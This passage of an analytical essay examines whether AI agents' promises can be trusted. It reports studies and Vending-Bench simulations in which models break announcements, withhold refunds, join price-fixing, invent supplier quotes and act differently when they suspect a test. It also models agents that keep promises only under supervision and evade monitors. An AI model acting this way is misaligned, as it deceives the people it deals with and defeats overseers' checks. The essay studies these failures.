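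That is poor evidence of a sense of honour, because a model that had one should at least notice a broken promise. But the models had not chosen these announcements, and the rules did not penalise ignoring them. A person might not feel bound by a promise assigned to them in this way either.

A companion study removes this objection. In the experiments by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, five agents played ten rounds together, and in each round every agent wrote a private plan, made its own public announcement and then acted. The study covered GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick, with about 126,000 observations. How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game, even when all five agents ran on the same model:

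| Model | A game in which it mostly kept its word | A game in which it often broke it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% broken, when the least effort by anyone sets the reward for all | 96.7% broken, when diners split a bill |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% broken, in the same effort game | 61.9% broken, when one player must bear a cost or all lose |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% broken, when a lake collapses if the group overfishes | 98.6% broken, when a bar is enjoyable only if under half attend |

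In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90 percent of the breaches were already in the agent's private plan. The model wrote these plans itself, so they may not fully explain how it reached its decision, but they make it unlikely that the agent simply forgot what it had announced.

Breaking an announcement did not always harm the other players. In the restaurant game, the Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive meal and then nearly always ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each on average, close to the 3 that everyone gets when all order cheaply. The GPT agents broke their word about as often, but by ordering the expensive meal, and they earned 2 each. Someone who knew only how often each model broke its promises would have thought them equally bad partners.

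In the restaurant game, Claude's agents broke every announcement in the first round, before they had seen any results. They broke 6 percent in the second round and between 12 and 28 percent after that. People with a settled habit of keeping their word would not start this way. The agents may have learned that honesty got better results in this group, in which case the improvement gives a promisee evidence about the value of future dealings but little about m.

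In mixed groups of models, some treated announcements as binding and others didn't. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. So a customer shouldn't assume that an agent treats its own "I will" as a binding promise.

Other set-ups produce far fewer broken promises. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents decided how much to contribute to a common pool. A Qwen model broke about 19 of its 143 explicit promises (13.3 percent), roughly ten times the rate of any other model. Grok contributed very little but seldom misled anyone about it, so a partner could at least plan for its low contributions.

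### Refunds and truces in a simulated business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gives agents a longer and more realistic task in its Vending-Bench simulation. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, trying to earn as much as possible. Inc. reported that in an early 2026 version of the test, Claude Opus 4.6 offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then changed its mind. According to reasoning quoted by the blog astral100, the model considered telling the customer that the refund was on its way and rejected this as dishonest, but still decided not to pay because the sum wasn't "worth the hassle".

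Later models did no better on refunds. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 paid out $8.54 in refunds over six runs against rival agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring customers' emails carried no clear penalty. It was right, because the simulation answered every complaint to management with the same automatic reply and took no action. These figures cover refunds in general, and Opus 5 may not have promised all the refunds it withheld.

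Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with its rivals, against two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Keeping some of these agreements would have harmed customers. Vending Times (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol proposing a minimum price and soon selling below it. An AI that followed the law would refuse to make such an agreement. The broken truces are still a bad sign for anyone relying on these models' promises, since the models made them freely and broke them when they could get a better price.

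Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported on three newer models, each of which ran the business alone six times and competed against the others in four games. GPT-6 Sol sold stock that it had promised to withdraw from sale. Opus 5 had proposed or joined price-fixing in all six of its competitive games, but Opus 5.5 considered it about thirty times and refused every time. However, Opus 5.5 had hardly improved on other wrongdoing that seems closely related. It still refused refunds and invented price quotes to get better terms from suppliers.

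GPT-6 Astra, which by Andon Labs' account never lied, earned the most in this test, averaging $15,515 against $9,235 for Opus 5.5, so honesty was not a handicap. That is encouraging for anyone dealing with Astra, but it also means the simulation doesn't show what Astra would do if honesty reduced its earnings.

A model's record may also be a poor guide to its successor's behavior. In May, Andon Labs found Claude Opus 4.8 much better behaved than earlier versions, but in June its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5 had returned to the old tactics. In other Andon Labs business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

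All of these agents had instructions to make money, and their customers were simulated, so nobody lost real money when a refund didn't arrive. An agent with different instructions might behave better. But many companies will tell their agents to make money, and a promisee usually can't see an agent's instructions.

### What training has achieved

Training can change how a model behaves in situations quite unlike the ones it trained on. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models then almost entirely stopped misbehaving in a test that put them in fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved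 its score on that test but not its conduct in separate audits.

This suggests that a developer who wants a model to keep its promises should teach it why promises matter and let it advise people about their own promises. A model drilled on refund requests might pay refunds but break other promises. Anyone relying on its promises should therefore distrust a good score on any test that resembles the training.

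In the Vending-Bench results, Opus 5.5 no longer fixed prices but still used false quotes, which suggests that a model can improve in one kind of conduct without improving in another.

### When the model knows it is a test

A test of promise-keeping is informative only if the model behaves as it would outside the test. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that was sometimes aware of being in a simulation. This awareness sometimes led it to excuse bad conduct because no real people were affected, and at other times to wonder what penalties the designers had programmed in. When Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical, it seemed to do so from fear of the consequences, whereas the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons.

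Suppose an agent is either faithful, meaning it always keeps its promises, or opportunistic, meaning it breaks 30 percent of them when it thinks nobody is checking. A customer considers the two equally likely, and then the agent passes 20 tests. If an opportunist can't recognise a test, it has less than one chance in a thousand of passing them all, so the customer can be almost certain that the agent is faithful. If an opportunist recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, it passes all 20 about 54 percent of the time, so the customer should put the chance that the agent is faithful at only 65 percent. If an opportunist recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, the 20 passes are no evidence of faithfulness, and the chance stays at 50 percent.

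More tests help as long as the agent fails to recognise some of them. An agent that keeps its promises only when it recognises a test, and recognises nine in ten, would almost certainly break a promise in at least one of 200 tests. But an agent that misses everyday tests may still recognise the dramatic ones that matter for large promises. Nobody can safely give an AI real control of an army or a power grid to see whether it gives that control back. An intelligent AI could therefore conclude that any chance to seize power that appears while people can still stop it is probably a test.

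### Good conduct under supervision

Supervision causes a similar problem even if the agent never suspects a test. When an agent keeps a promise, an observer learns only that m is at least g − s − b − δv/(1−δ). An agent that could gain 100 by cheating but faces an expected sanction of 150 would keep its word even if it had no honour (m = 0), so a thousand such kept promises would not show that m is above zero. To learn anything about m, the observer has to look at cases in which the other deterrents add up to less than the gain from cheating. Developers who supervise their agents closely have few such cases, and relaxing supervision to create them would be risky.

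Training under supervision can teach a model to keep its promises only when it is being watched. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for each promise it keeps, 3 for each breach its supervisors miss, and −5 for each breach they catch. The supervisors check 80 percent of cases. A model that can't tell which cases they check averages −3.4 per promise if it breaks them, so it learns to keep them all and receives 1 each time. A model that can tell averages 1.4 by keeping its promises in the checked cases and breaking them in the rest. Training therefore rewards this model for a disposition that a promisee should fear, while its supervisors see only kept promises.

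### Looking inside the model

A model's behaviour can't show whether it keeps its promises because it is committed to its word or because it is waiting for its supervisors to leave. Researchers might be able to tell if they could read its reasons directly. Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, and it exposed Opus 4.6's second thoughts about the $3.50 refund. But written reasoning can leave out important information. In the one-round games run by Shi and colleagues, most of the models usually broke their promises without mentioning it. A monitor (a program that checks a model for signs of bad faith) would have found little to flag in such reasoning.

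Even a fairly accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms if insincere promises were rare. Suppose one promise in a thousand is insincere, and a monitor detects 90 percent of insincere promises but also flags 5 percent of sincere ones. Out of 1,000 promises, it would raise about 51 alarms, of which about 50 would be false. Investigators could look into all 51, so the monitor would help them choose which promises to check further, but a promisee couldn't use it to decide whom to trust. If a developer trained the model until the alarms stopped, the model might have learned to keep its word, or to think about breaking it in ways that the monitor missed.

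A better monitor would make promises by today's agents more credible, because most of those promises fall due while the same model is still running. For a promise that falls due years later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets a harder standard. People would have to work out from a young AI how the far more capable system it becomes will make its choices. A perfect monitor can show that the young AI means what it says, but the young AI may be wrong about what that later system will do.
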